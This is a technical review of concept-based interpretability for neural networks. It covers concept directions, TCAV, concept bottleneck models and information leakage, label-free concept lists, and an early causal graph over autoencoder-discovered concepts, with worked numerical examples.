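# Discovering Concepts from Neural Activations and Learning How They Depend on One Another

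## What concepts, vocabularies and dependencies are

Concept-based interpretability research explains what a neural network does in terms of properties that people recognise, such as "wheel" or "fur", instead of pixels or raw internal numbers. Some researchers choose the properties beforehand and look for them in the network. Others let an algorithm find recurring patterns inside the network, then work out what each pattern corresponds to. Some work also connects the discovered concepts in a graph, where a line or arrow between two concepts represents some dependency between them. These graphs are harder to interpret than to draw, because an arrow from "wheel" to "truck" can represent at least four different claims, and good evidence for one may not support another.

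### Layers, activations and directions

A neural network computes its output through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them using weights set by training, applies a simple non-linear function to the sums (a common one replaces negative values with zero) and passes the resulting list to the next layer. A layer's activation is the list it produces for one input. For example, a layer with 512 units turns a photograph into 512 numbers. Many image networks keep a separate list for each patch of the picture, and language models keep one for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, write the network as f = g ∘ h, where h maps an input x to its activation h(x) at the chosen layer and g computes the output from that activation.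 They define a concept as a function that gives every input a value between 0 (absent) and 1 (present).

Most methods for finding a concept inside the network assume that it corresponds to a direction. An activation h(x) of 512 numbers is a point in a space with 512 dimensions, and a direction in that space is another list of 512 numbers, v, scaled to length one. The strength of the concept on an input x is the inner product v · h(x), which is calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. With three numbers in place of 512, the activation (2, 1, 5) and the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) give 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 5 = 2.0, which is how far the point lies along the direction. Methods usually also set a threshold and count the concept as active when its strength exceeds that threshold.

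Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give the example of an activation that extends far along a "furriness" direction, which represents the input as strongly involving fur. They warn that how far an activation extends along a direction does not always represent an amount of the property. A larger value may well track more loudness or weight, but the Golden Gate Bridge does not come in degrees, so the value is better understood as how salient the bridge is in the input, or how much evidence the input gives for it.

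Concept directions need not be perpendicular. A high-dimensional space can fit far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, so a layer can represent more concepts than it has units. Researchers call this superposition. It causes interference, because an input that raises the reading for one concept also slightly raises the reading for any concept whose direction overlaps with the first. Two concepts can therefore seem related because their directions overlap.

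Researchers have to test whether a given concept is a direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists concepts that fit, such as the sentiment of film reviews, and concepts that do not, such as the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. It argues that the claim that a concept is a direction can be tested only for a specific model, layer, concept and set of inputs. The survey also separates two questions that the literature often conflates: whether a linear formula can read a concept from an activation, and whether later layers use that concept. To show that they do, a researcher has to change the activation and see whether the output changes accordingly.

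### Two kinds of vocabulary

A predefined vocabulary is a list of concepts that people choose, or a language model writes, before anyone examines the network. The method then checks whether and how the network encodes each concept. A discovered vocabulary comes from the activations alone, without examples of any concept. The algorithm typically searches for a set of directions whose weighted sums closely reconstruct the activations, as sparse autoencoders do. These directions are only numbered at first, and some are never named. To name direction 217, for example, a person or a language model looks at the inputs on which it is strongest and calls it "wheel" if they all show wheels.

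A predefined vocabulary is attractive because its meanings are clear from the start. However, *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) points out that someone must supply training examples for every concept, which is often too expensive or impossible. The list may also divide the world up differently from the network. Black and white is the natural vocabulary for someone watching the board game Othello, but it was the wrong one for a small language model, described by Lee and colleagues, that was trained on records of the game. When researchers used a linear formula to read from the model whether a square held a black or a white stone, they succeeded only 62 to 75% of the time. When they used "my stone" and "your stone" instead, accuracy reached 99% in a middle layer.

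Omitting even one concept from the list can also make the rest useless for prediction. Yeh and colleagues describe a hypothetical model whose output depends on whether an odd number of m yes-or-no properties are true, where each property is independent and true with probability one half. Someone who knows all m values can predict the output perfectly, but with any one value missing, their prediction will be right only half the time.

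Discovery does not require a person to list the concepts first, and it allows a check on how much the vocabulary leaves out. Kůr and colleagues consider what happens when the rebuilt activations replace the originals in the rest of the network. They show that if the output never changes more than L times as fast as the activation, the error in the output is at most L times the error in the rebuilt activation, so perfect rebuilding leaves the output unchanged. This guarantee covers the vocabulary as a whole. A set of directions can rebuild every activation even if some of the directions have wrong names or nobody can name them. The guarantee also doesn't cover how one direction depends on another.

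Concepts, whether predefined or discovered, can be used to explain a network after training or built into its computation. An explanation added after training leaves the network's weights unchanged and can be unfaithful, meaning that it disagrees with what the network actually computes. A model built to use concepts calculates their values as an intermediate step, so its output follows from them by construction. Two well-known methods with predefined vocabularies illustrate the difference. TCAV measures how sensitive a trained network's output is to a concept that people define by examples, while a concept bottleneck model (CBM) first predicts named concepts and then predicts its output from those. Building concepts into a model determines how they are used to produce the output, but not how they relate to one another.

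### Four meanings of an edge

A graph consists of nodes, which here are concepts, and edges that join them. If the edges are arrows and following them never leads back to the starting node, the graph is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. If an arrow runs from A to B, A is a parent of B. These definitions do not specify what an arrow means.

The weakest sense of dependence is co-activation, which means that concepts A and B are active on the same inputs more often than expected by chance. Co-activation is symmetric, so an arrow between A and B gives no more information than a plain line.

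An edge can also mean that B is a special case of A. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) draw arrows from a general parent to a more specific child, and expect the parent to be present whenever the child is. They therefore measure P(parent active | child active), the share of inputs activating the child that also activate the parent. Their relation is broader than "is a kind of". It links sport to tennis, but also tennis to tennis racket, and it includes hierarchies that run from wholes to their parts. One failure they report is a hierarchy that groups concepts that merely happen to be active together.

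On a third reading, the network uses A to help compute B. For example, the strength of "wheel" at one layer helps determine the strength of "truck" at a later one. This kind of dependency is specific to a network, so it may exist in one network but not in another trained on the same photographs.

Finally, an edge can mean that A causes B in the world. This is easy to confuse with an edge that describes the network's computation, and the two can point in opposite directions. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen et al., 2025) distinguishes a model's prediction from the attribute it predicts. The input always causes the prediction but rarely causes the attribute. For example, a classifier outputs "truck" because of a photograph's pixels, which look as they do because a truck was there. The edge may therefore run from "wheel" to "truck" in the network,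 while in the process that produced the photograph it runs from the truck to the visible wheels.

### Observation and intervention

Claims about computation and claims about causation in the world are both about what would happen if something changed. The standard way to write such claims is a structural equation model (SEM), which gives each variable an equation of the form B := f(parents of B, noise). The parents are the variables in the model that directly affect B, and the noise stands for every influence outside the model. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged. In the model's graph, where an arrow runs from each parent to the variable it affects, this removes the arrows into the changed variable and keeps the arrows out of it.

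Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) uses an invented population to show how intervening differs from observing. Half the people exercise, and none of them are overweight or have heart disease. Of those who don't exercise, one third are overweight and one third have heart disease, independently of each other. Heart disease therefore affects one in six people overall, but one in three overweight people, because only people who don't exercise are overweight. If we intervene to make everyone overweight, the rate of heart disease stays at one in six, because the equation for heart disease includes exercise but not weight. In symbols, P(heart disease | overweight) = 1/3, while P(heart disease | do(overweight)) = 1/6.

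*Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) shows that, for three variables related by linear equations with bell-curve (Gaussian) noise, the chain X → Y → W, the same chain reversed, and the fork X ← Y → W can all produce exactly the same data. Yet changing X changes W only in the first graph. A researcher cannot choose among the graphs just by collecting a larger sample, and needs either an intervention or further assumptions, for instance about the shape of the noise.

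A concept can also seem related to a model's output without affecting it. Yeh and colleagues describe a classifier that responds only to an animal's colour, in a dataset where 90% of the cats are white and 90% of the dogs are black. "Cat" will look closely related to the output, but changing the species while keeping the colour would not change the output.

Neural networks are easier to experiment on than human populations because an experimenter can set any activation by hand. An ablation is an intervention that sets a concept to zero. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger et al., 2023) compares it to the study of brain lesions. If the concept is a direction v, one way to ablate it is to subtract the part of the activation that lies along v. With v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the activation (2, 1, 5) from the earlier example becomes (0.8, −0.6, 5), whose strength along v is zero.

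### A worked example: wheels and trucks

Suppose that a method has discovered two concepts in an image network, that people have named them "wheel" and "truck", and that 1,000 images give these invented counts:

| | "truck" active | "truck" inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "wheel" active | 190 | 210 | 400 |
| "wheel" inactive | 10 | 590 | 600 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

If the two concepts were independent, both would be active on about 0.4 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 80 images. The actual count is 190, and chance would seldom move it more than about a dozen from 80, so this is strong evidence of co-activation in this collection of images. It doesn't establish dependency in any of the other three meanings. For example, an earlier concept such as "road" that raised both "wheel" and "truck" could produce the same table.

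The Jaccard overlap divides the number of images where both concepts are active by the number where at least one is: 190 / (400 + 200 − 190) = 190/410 = 0.46. It also measures co-activation and has no direction. Its maximum depends on how often each concept is active. With totals of 400 and 200, the overlap cannot exceed 200/400 = 0.5, so 0.46 is close to the highest possible value, and a rule that kept only edges above 0.5 would discard this pair however closely the concepts were linked.

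Conditional probabilities differ by direction. P(wheel | truck) = 190/200 = 0.95, while P(truck | wheel) = 190/400 = 0.475. This asymmetry would fit "truck" being a kind of "wheel", but it equally fits the actual relation, in which wheels are parts of a truck, and the counts cannot distinguish the two. The asymmetry also follows from the totals alone. By the definition of conditional probability, the ratio of the two figures always equals the ratio of the totals, here 400/200 = 2, so the more common of two co-active concepts always comes out as the "parent". Whether 0.95 is high depends on how often "wheel" is active overall. It is active on 40% of all images, so independence would predict only 0.40. If it were active on 95% of them, independence would predict exactly 0.95.

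The experimenter now sets "wheel" to zero on an image where both concepts are active, and the strength of "truck" falls from 2.0 to 1.5. This is evidence that "wheel" helps to compute "truck", which the counts could not provide. The drop indicates that "wheel" contributes a quarter of the strength of "truck" on this image. The remaining 1.5 comes from other sources, so "truck" does not depend entirely on "wheel" here.

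The size of the drop depends on what replaces the original value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary value for a network's components and may not be neutral, and that a popular alternative is to substitute an average. Suppose the equation on this image is truck := 1.5 + 0.5 × wheel, and "wheel" has strength 1.0 wherever it is active and zero elsewhere. Its average over the collection is then 0.4. Inserting that average gives a "truck" strength of 1.7, a drop of 0.3 instead of the 0.5 from inserting zero. Zero is an ordinary value for "wheel", which is off in 600 images, but "truck" occurs without "wheel" in only 10, so the ablation puts the network in a state that rarely occurs. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) favours inserting the value from another real input, because every replacement then occurs naturally.

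The drop can also have other causes. If the experimenter reads both concepts at the same layer, and the inner product of their directions is 0.5, then subtracting a "wheel" component of 1.0 lowers "truck" by exactly 0.5 through geometry alone. Reading "truck" at a later layer helps, but many networks copy activations forward, so the experimenter still needs to check the overlap. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) cites a finding by Makelov and colleagues that replacing part of an activation can alter behaviour by activating a pathway that the network does not normally use. Even an ablation without these problems measures the total effect along every route. If "wheel" acts on "truck" only through "axle", a correct DAG has arrows from "wheel" to "axle" and from "axle" to "truck", but none directly between "wheel" and "truck". To test for a direct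 arrow, the experimenter would have to hold "axle" fixed while removing "wheel".

The drop from 2.0 to 1.5 does not show whether "truck" is a special case of "wheel", because a network can compute one concept from another without the two forming a hierarchy. The counts and the ablation also do not establish causation in the world, because the counts describe a collection of photographs, the ablation describes one network's response to them, and neither involved changing anything about a truck.

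## Concepts named in advance (2018–2020)

The wheel-and-truck example started with a known direction for "wheel". Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) and concept bottleneck models (CBMs) both start with a named concept and obtain such a direction, or a unit that serves the same purpose. Both methods relate concepts to a network's output, but neither produces a graph of concepts. Researchers found problems in those relations that also affect relations between two concepts.

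### Testing with concept activation vectors

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017; conference version 2018) presented TCAV. In one example, an analyst wants to know how much the concept "striped" matters when an image classifier outputs "zebra". The analyst runs photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs through the network, records the activations at one layer, and fits a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. This classifier is a flat boundary through activation space, with most striped images on one side and most random images on the other. The concept activation vector (CAV), v, is the unit vector perpendicular to this boundary, pointing towards the striped side.

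The next step measures whether the output responds to that direction. As before, h(x) is the activation for image x and g computes the output from it; g_k is the score for class k. The sensitivity of the class to the concept on image x is the directional derivative:

S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [g_k(h(x) + εv) − g_k(h(x))] / ε = ∇g_k(h(x)) · v

The gradient ∇g_k lists how fast the class score changes with each number in the activation. If the gradient for one zebra photograph is (0.5, −0.2, 1.0) and v is (0.6, 0.8, 0), then S(x) = 0.30 − 0.16 + 0 = 0.14, so a small push towards "striped" raises the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images on which S(x) is positive:

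TCAV = (images in class k with S(x) > 0) / (all images in class k)

A score of 0.8 means the push helps on 80 of 100 zebra photographs. A score near 0.5 means it has no consistent effect. The score depends only on the sign of S(x), so the 80 effects could be large or tiny.

A linear classifier will produce some direction from any two sets of images, even random ones. Kim and colleagues therefore refit the CAV many times, typically 500, with a different random set each time, and keep the concept only if a t-test rules out an average score of 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut et al., 2024) describes the test as a comparison with the scores of random vectors. In one layer, the test removed "dotted", which had a misleadingly high score for zebras.

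Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV in an experiment where they could check the answer. They wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks on them, replacing a different share of the captions with random words for each network. They then measured accuracy on photographs without captions to determine whether each network relied on the picture or the caption. The TCAV scores agreed closely with these results. For cabs, the picture concept scored high in every network, and for cucumbers it scored higher as the captions became less reliable. Fifty people who were shown saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect the output, identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The experiment is good evidence for TCAV because removing the captions directly tests whether a network relies on them, though a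 picture and a caption are unusually easy to tell apart.

A TCAV score is evidence that the network uses the concept to compute the class, since S(x) predicts the result of changing the activation. However, S(x) describes the effect of an infinitely small change, and setting a concept to zero may have a different effect. Interpreting the score this way also assumes that v represents "striped" and nothing else.

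### Concept bottleneck models

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) make the concepts part of the computation. They resize one layer of a network to have one unit per concept, and train those units to match concept labels that people supplied for the training images. The activation h(x) at that layer is then a list ĉ of predicted concepts, and g predicts the label from ĉ alone. For a knee X-ray, the concepts include "bone spur" and "narrow joint space", and the label is the severity of arthritis.

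They compare three ways of training the model. An independent bottleneck trains the two halves separately: h learns to predict concepts from images, and g learns to predict the label from the true concepts, although in use it receives h's predictions. A sequential bottleneck trains h first and then fits g to h's predictions, so that g can adapt to h's mistakes. A joint bottleneck trains both at once by minimising this sum over the training examples:

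L_Y(g(h(x)), y) + λ Σ_j L_j(h_j(x), c_j)

L_Y measures the error in the label y, L_j measures the error in concept j, and λ sets the weight of the concept errors. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network whose middle layer need not match any concept.

The knee experiment used 36,369 X-rays, ten concepts that radiologists had graded, and a severity scale from 0 to 3. The bird experiment used 11,788 photographs of 200 species and 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour. For the ordinary network, which has no concept units, Koh and colleagues fitted linear formulas to read the concepts from its activations. The knee figures are root-mean-square errors and the bird figures are shares of wrong answers:

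| Model | Knee severity | Knee concepts | Bird species | Bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The bottleneck did not worsen predictions on the knees, but it lowered accuracy on the birds by two to seven percentage points. Linear probes on a network that had not been trained on the concepts recovered them less accurately than the bottleneck model did, which is evidence against TCAV's approach of looking for concepts after training.

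A person can also correct a concept and let the model recompute the label. For example, a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can overwrite its value. Koh and colleagues simulated this by inserting true values from the dataset, and correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the error in predicted severity from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Without corrections, the independent bottleneck was slightly worse than the others, but it was better once all ten concepts were correct, which makes sense because its g was trained on true concepts. But in a joint knee model with λ lowered from 1 to 0.01, inserting the true concepts slightly increased the error.

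Correcting a concept's value intervenes on the model, not the patient, so the effect is evidence only about the model's computation. Koh and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which swelling accompanies severe arthritis but does not cause it. Correcting the model's value for "swelling" could still improve its arthritis grade, even though making a knee swell would not cause arthritis.

The label predictor g in a standard CBM takes the concepts as separate inputs. A g with several layers can weigh them in combination, but the model never computes one concept from another, so setting "black wing" to true does not lower its value for "red wing". Koh and colleagues handled this outside the model by grouping the bird concepts that describe the same property and correcting each group together. Later bottleneck models learn relations among the named concepts.

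Both methods need a list of concepts with examples or labels for each. A CBM needs far more of these examples or labels than TCAV does. With TCAV, Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures per concept to find that "arms" mattered more for the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried. The list must also cover what the network uses. Yeh and colleagues point out that TCAV can establish that a concept is related to a prediction, but several mildly related concepts may pass the test while the main one is missing from the list. In a CBM, an omission can reduce accuracy. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) reports that an independent bottleneck trained on the bird photographs with only 22 concepts identified the species 47.6% of the time.

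### CAVs that vary with the examples

A CAV is noisy because it depends on which random examples are used to train it. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) kept the concept examples fixed and proved, under mild assumptions, that the variance of the CAV shrinks as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. Their experiments on images, text and tabular data agreed with this result.

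The TCAV score may still be unstable. If S(x) is close to zero for some zebra photographs, a tiny change in the CAV can flip its sign, which changes the score. An analyst might get 0.7 in one run and conclude that the concept matters, then get 0.5 in the next and conclude that it does not. Wenkmann and Garreau show that averaging the score over s independent runs reduces its variance in proportion to 1/s. They therefore recommend several runs with modest random sets for a stable score, and one large random set for a stable CAV direction.

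Repetition does not help if the concept examples are too few or poorly chosen. *FastCAV* (2025) recommends at least 60 examples per concept, twice as many as in the dumbbell test. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) found that different collections of labelled images led to very different explanations. In a skin-cancer task, Nicolson and colleagues found that the choice of negative examples could substantially change what a CAV meant.

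Nicolson and colleagues also found that a CAV can represent more than its name suggests. A "striped" CAV may also respond to red, so its TCAV score would include the effect of red. Or it may represent stripes only on the left of the picture. Kim and colleagues had expected related concepts to overlap, and proposed fitting a CAV to separate one directly from another, such as brown hair from black hair. That helps an analyst compare the two, but does not establish that the network uses either.

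A graph whose nodes were CAVs would have the same faults. Two CAVs may overlap because of the photographs the analyst chose, and an edge based on the overlap would partly reflect that choice. Edges between layers are also a problem because "striped" may not be the same concept at both layers. Nicolson and colleagues show that adding a concept's CAV at one layer does not generally have the same effect as adding its CAV at a later layer.

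### Leakage

A CBM may not fully avoid these problems, even though people label every concept. Each unit holds a number rather than a yes or no, and that number can contain information that the label does not, a problem researchers call leakage.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested whether a concept unit carries information beyond its concept. They trained knee models with a single concept each and compared each model with a predictor given the true value of the same concept. If the unit held only its concept, the model could hardly beat that predictor. The jointly trained models beat it for all ten concepts, with errors of 0.44 to 0.50 against 0.59 to 0.80, so the unit must have been passing on other information about severity. The gap was much smaller for independently trained models, whose errors were mostly close to the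 predictor's. In the bird models, saliency maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, but Margeloiu and colleagues caution that saliency methods may not suit this purpose.

Training h without any knowledge of the final task does not prevent leakage either. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) trained a sequential bottleneck on handwritten digits with two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", after removing every 4 and 5 from the data. Both concepts were therefore false for every image, so their labels could not help decide whether a digit was odd or even. A second network given the two predicted probabilities was still correct 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predicted probability that an image is a 4 depends on how far the image lies from the boundary between 4s and other digits. That distance differs between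 digits, for example between a 9 and a 2, and the second network learned to use those differences.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) distinguishes leakage about the task from leakage about other concepts. It defines both using mutual information, I(A; B), the amount that knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Task leakage means that the unit Ĉ_i for concept C_i is more informative about the label Y than the true concept is, so I(Ĉ_i; Y) exceeds I(C_i; Y). Leakage between concepts means that the unit is more informative about another concept C_j than the true concept is, so I(Ĉ_i; C_j) exceeds I(C_i; C_j). Leakage between concepts matters for any graph built from concept scores, because the scores for "wheel" and "truck" can be more closely related than wheels and trucks are in the labelled images.

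One remedy for leakage is a "hard" bottleneck, which trains the concepts separately and rounds each to yes or no before passing it on. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* treats such models as free of leakage by definition. Mahinpei and colleagues are less confident, because even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more about their digit data than one might expect.

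Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the fault lies in the training objective. It rewards a unit for containing everything about its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing more, so a unit could encode the entire image and still satisfy the objective. To measure this extra information, they left known factors off the concept list and estimated how much of the uncertainty about those factors the units removed, beyond what the true concepts removed. On MPI3D, a set of images generated from known factors, the figure for a factor relevant to the task was 28.1% in a CBM and 35.0% in an ordinary network. On the bird photographs, it was 3.8% in both. The difference was larger on Shapes3D, a similar generated set, where the figure was 18.1% in a CBM and 45.5% in an ordinary network.

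Their alternative adds a penalty that makes each unit predictable from its concept label alone. At the strictest setting, measured leakage on MPI3D fell to zero and accuracy at naming the object's shape fell from 99.9% to 24.9%. The concepts remained perfectly predictable, so the standard CBM's shape accuracy had depended almost entirely on information outside its concept list. On the birds, the same setting lowered accuracy by about four percentage points and reduced leakage only from 3.8% to 2.4%.

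Espinosa Zarlenga replies that some leakage is necessary, because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. He added 500 unnamed units to a bird model with 22 concepts, and trained it to predict the species well even after someone had set every concept to its true value. It reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for the independent bottleneck. The two models' concepts were almost equally accurate, and the new model responded better to corrections. For each species, the two models shared an average of 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted inputs, about as many as two independent bottlenecks trained from different random starts. Without the special training, the average was 2.0.

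Espinosa Zarlenga makes a strong case that a leaky model can be accurate and correctable, but these results concern predicting species from concepts. They do not establish that two concept scores vary together only when the concepts do, which must be true to draw an edge between the concepts from their scores.

### The case for named concepts

People can check the unit for a named concept against labels. If a unit for "black wing" disagrees with the labels on 30% of photographs, it represents that concept poorly. Agreement is weaker evidence that a unit is good, because even a unit that predicts its concept perfectly may contain other information, which is called leakage. A discovered direction can't be checked against labels in this way, because nobody has said in advance what it should match.

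Naming a concept also lets experts correct a network they know nothing about. When Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that graded diabetic eye disease, a type of aneurysm typical of moderate disease had a high score for the mild grade. The network did often grade mild cases as moderate, and the doctor they consulted said she would like to tell it to give this type of aneurysm less weight.

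Concept labels can improve the model as well. In the knee experiment, a sequential bottleneck trained on about a quarter of the data matched an ordinary network trained on all of it. For another test, Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misidentified the species 62.7% of the time, and the joint bottleneck 48.2%. A concept such as "black wing" occurs in many species, and so against many backgrounds, which makes the background less useful for predicting it. Koh and colleagues do not expect an arbitrary list of concepts to give the same protection against changes in background.

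Ramaswamy and colleagues identify two limits on these benefits. Concepts are often harder for a network to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain, and explanations with more than about 32 concepts become much less useful to people.

### Lists written by a language model

The main practical obstacle to a CBM is the labelling it requires. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) removed this obstacle using two other models. They asked the language model GPT-3 for the most important features for recognising each class, the things most often seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to. They then deleted concepts that were longer than 30 characters, too similar to a class name or to one another, or apparently absent from the training images.

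CLIP, a model that turns images and text into comparable lists of numbers, replaces the human labeller. For image x_i and concept text t_j, the inner product P_ij = E_I(x_i) · E_T(t_j) measures how well the two match, where E_I and E_T are CLIP's image and text encoders. Each concept unit is a weighted sum of the original network's activations, and training adjusts the weights until the unit's values across all images follow the same pattern as CLIP's scores for that concept. To compare the two sets of numbers, the method standardises them, cubes them so that strong matches count most, and takes their cosine similarity. Oikarinen and colleagues discard any concept whose similarity is below 0.45 on held-out images, then fit a linear label predictor with only 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class.

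On ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, the model reached 71.95% accuracy with 4,505 concepts, compared with 76.13% for the original network. On the bird dataset, it reached 74.31%, compared with 76.70%. The number of weights per class is close to the limit that Ramaswamy and colleagues found for people, but the full list of concepts far exceeds it.

The concepts in a "label-free" model come from GPT-3, not from the network. GPT-3 writes the list from the class names before the concept layer exists, and the later steps can only delete entries. If the network relies on something that GPT-3 did not mention, no unit will represent it by name. The units' meanings also depend on CLIP, so a unit that matches CLIP's scores for "spotted" will reproduce CLIP's mistakes about spots. In *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, Schrodi, Schur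 and colleagues (2024) object that such methods assume the original network encodes the listed concepts, which nobody can know beforehand. They build their bottleneck from discovered concepts instead.

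## The first causal graph over discovered concepts (2018)

Two years before concept bottleneck models appeared, Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018) at the research company Charles River Analytics built a causal graph without a list of named concepts. In *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, they found concepts at several layers of an image classifier, switched them off at random and fitted a model of how each one affected later layers.

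A network already has a causal graph, whose nodes are its units and whose equations come from its weights. But someone who asks why a network detected a pedestrian wants an answer that mentions a head or a pair of legs, not unit 305. Harradon and colleagues also argue that there is no particular reason to treat single units as the right variables. If an engineer inserts two linear layers into a network, and the second exactly undoes the first, the output stays the same, but the activations between the two layers can be any reversible mixture of the original ones. They therefore looked for the most understandable representation that kept the information the classifier needed.

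### The autoencoders and their three losses

An autoencoder consists of an encoder c, which compresses an activation a into a code c(a), and a decoder d, which rebuilds the activation from the code. Here the code is a stack of feature images, and each feature image is one concept: a small map of how strongly the concept responds at each position in the picture. (Sparse autoencoders, which later became a common tool for discovery, usually have more units than the activation has numbers.)

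Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses. The "shallow" reconstruction loss is the total absolute difference between the rebuilt activation and the original:

L_shallow = |d(c(a)) − a|₁

The "deep" reconstruction loss compares the classifier's outputs. If r stands for all the layers after the autoencoder, then r(a) is the original list of class probabilities and r(d(c(a))) is the list computed from the rebuilt activation:

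L_deep = KL(r(a) ‖ r(d(c(a))))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two lists agree and grows as they differ more. If the original network gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.9 and the rebuilt activation gives 0.8, the loss is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.037. Harradon and colleagues weighted the deep loss much more heavily than the shallow one. This let the decoder alter an activation slightly as long as the classifier's output stayed the same, which gave the encoder more freedom to find readable concepts.

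The third loss rewards feature images that look interpretable. It combines a sparsity penalty, a cross-entropy term and total variation, which penalises differences between neighbouring positions and so favours connected patches over scattered dots. Harradon and colleagues give no formulas for these terms. They adjusted the weights of the three losses by factors of ten until the output seemed reasonable, so their judgement of what looked interpretable influenced which concepts they discovered.

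The idea of an interpretable code came from *Embedding Deep Networks into Visual Explanations* (Qi, Khorram and Li, 2017), which compressed a single layer near the output into a few concepts and required a weighted sum of those concepts to approximate one class score. That would not work at an early layer, where the activation represents little more than edges and no weighted sum of a few concepts could predict the class. The deep loss avoids this problem by using the rest of the network to make the prediction. Harradon and colleagues could therefore space three or four autoencoders through each network, although their published results for one network list five. They trained the shallowest first, inserted it into the network and then trained the next.

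### Switching concepts off

Switching off a concept can put a network in a state that no photograph would produce, as ablating "wheel" can. Harradon and colleagues expected editing the autoencoder's code to be safer than editing the activation directly, because the autoencoder has learned which parts of an activation vary together. They did not measure whether the edited activations still resembled natural ones. This is worth checking because *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that a wide range of intervention methods produced unnatural activations, though some were harmless.

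Their only intervention was to set an entire feature image to zero. For each training image, they zeroed each feature image independently with probability 0.1 and recorded the values of all the concepts. With the 14 concepts listed in their main results, this would switch off 1.4 concepts per image on average and leave about 23% of images untouched. Because the choice was random, it could not depend on the picture, so if a later concept tends to weaken when an earlier one is off, a shared cause such as "road" in the wheel-and-truck example cannot explain the difference.

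They then simplified the records by dropping feature images that hardly varied, averaging each remaining one over all positions, and sorting the averages into two bins, which we can call "low" and "high". A strong response in one corner and a weak response across the whole picture can have the same average, so the simplified data do not show whether a head was above a pair of shoulders or beside them.

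### A graph with fixed arrows

A Bayesian network is a DAG in which each node has a table giving the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. A concept with five two-valued parents needs a table of 2⁵ = 32 rows, and one with ten needs 1,024. Because the tables grow this quickly, Harradon and colleagues reduced each feature image to a single coarse value.

Harradon and colleagues estimated the numbers in the tables from data, but they chose the arrows themselves, drawing one from every concept at one level to every concept at the next. An arrow in their graph is therefore not evidence of a dependency. If "head" has no effect on "person", the arrow between them is still there, and only the table shows that the probability of "person" is the same with or without "head". *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, describes the method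 as learning the causal structure, but Harradon and colleagues call the structure "known" and suggest learning it as future work.

Layer order settles the direction of the arrows, because a later layer cannot affect an earlier one in this kind of network. There is no need to choose between a chain and its reverse. Layer order is less reliable for deciding which arrows to leave out. The graph has no arrows that skip a level, which would be correct if the concepts at each level carried all the information that passed through it. But two-valued averages lose some of that information, including the position of a response. An early concept could affect a much later one through that position, and the graph would have no arrow for the effect.

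Most of the arrows represent the network's computation, but those into the shallowest concepts do not. Harradon and colleagues made these concepts depend on the image's class label and any other labels it had. The classifier never receives the label, so these arrows can only describe how images come about in the world. The graph therefore makes claims about both the network and the world, and the random zeroing tests only those about the network.

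### Expected causal effect

To rank the concepts, Harradon and colleagues first define the effect of setting concept X_i to the value x_i on the probability that another variable X_j has the value x_j:

Effect(x_i → x_j, Z) = P(x_j | do(x_i), Z_i) − P(x_j | Z_i)

Z is whatever the analyst has observed, and Z_i is the part of it that does not lie downstream of X_i. The formula compares an intervention with no intervention. The expected causal effect then averages over the possible values of X_i, weighted by how likely each is given all the evidence:

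Expected effect = Σ P(X_i = x_i | Z) × Effect(x_i → x_j, Z)

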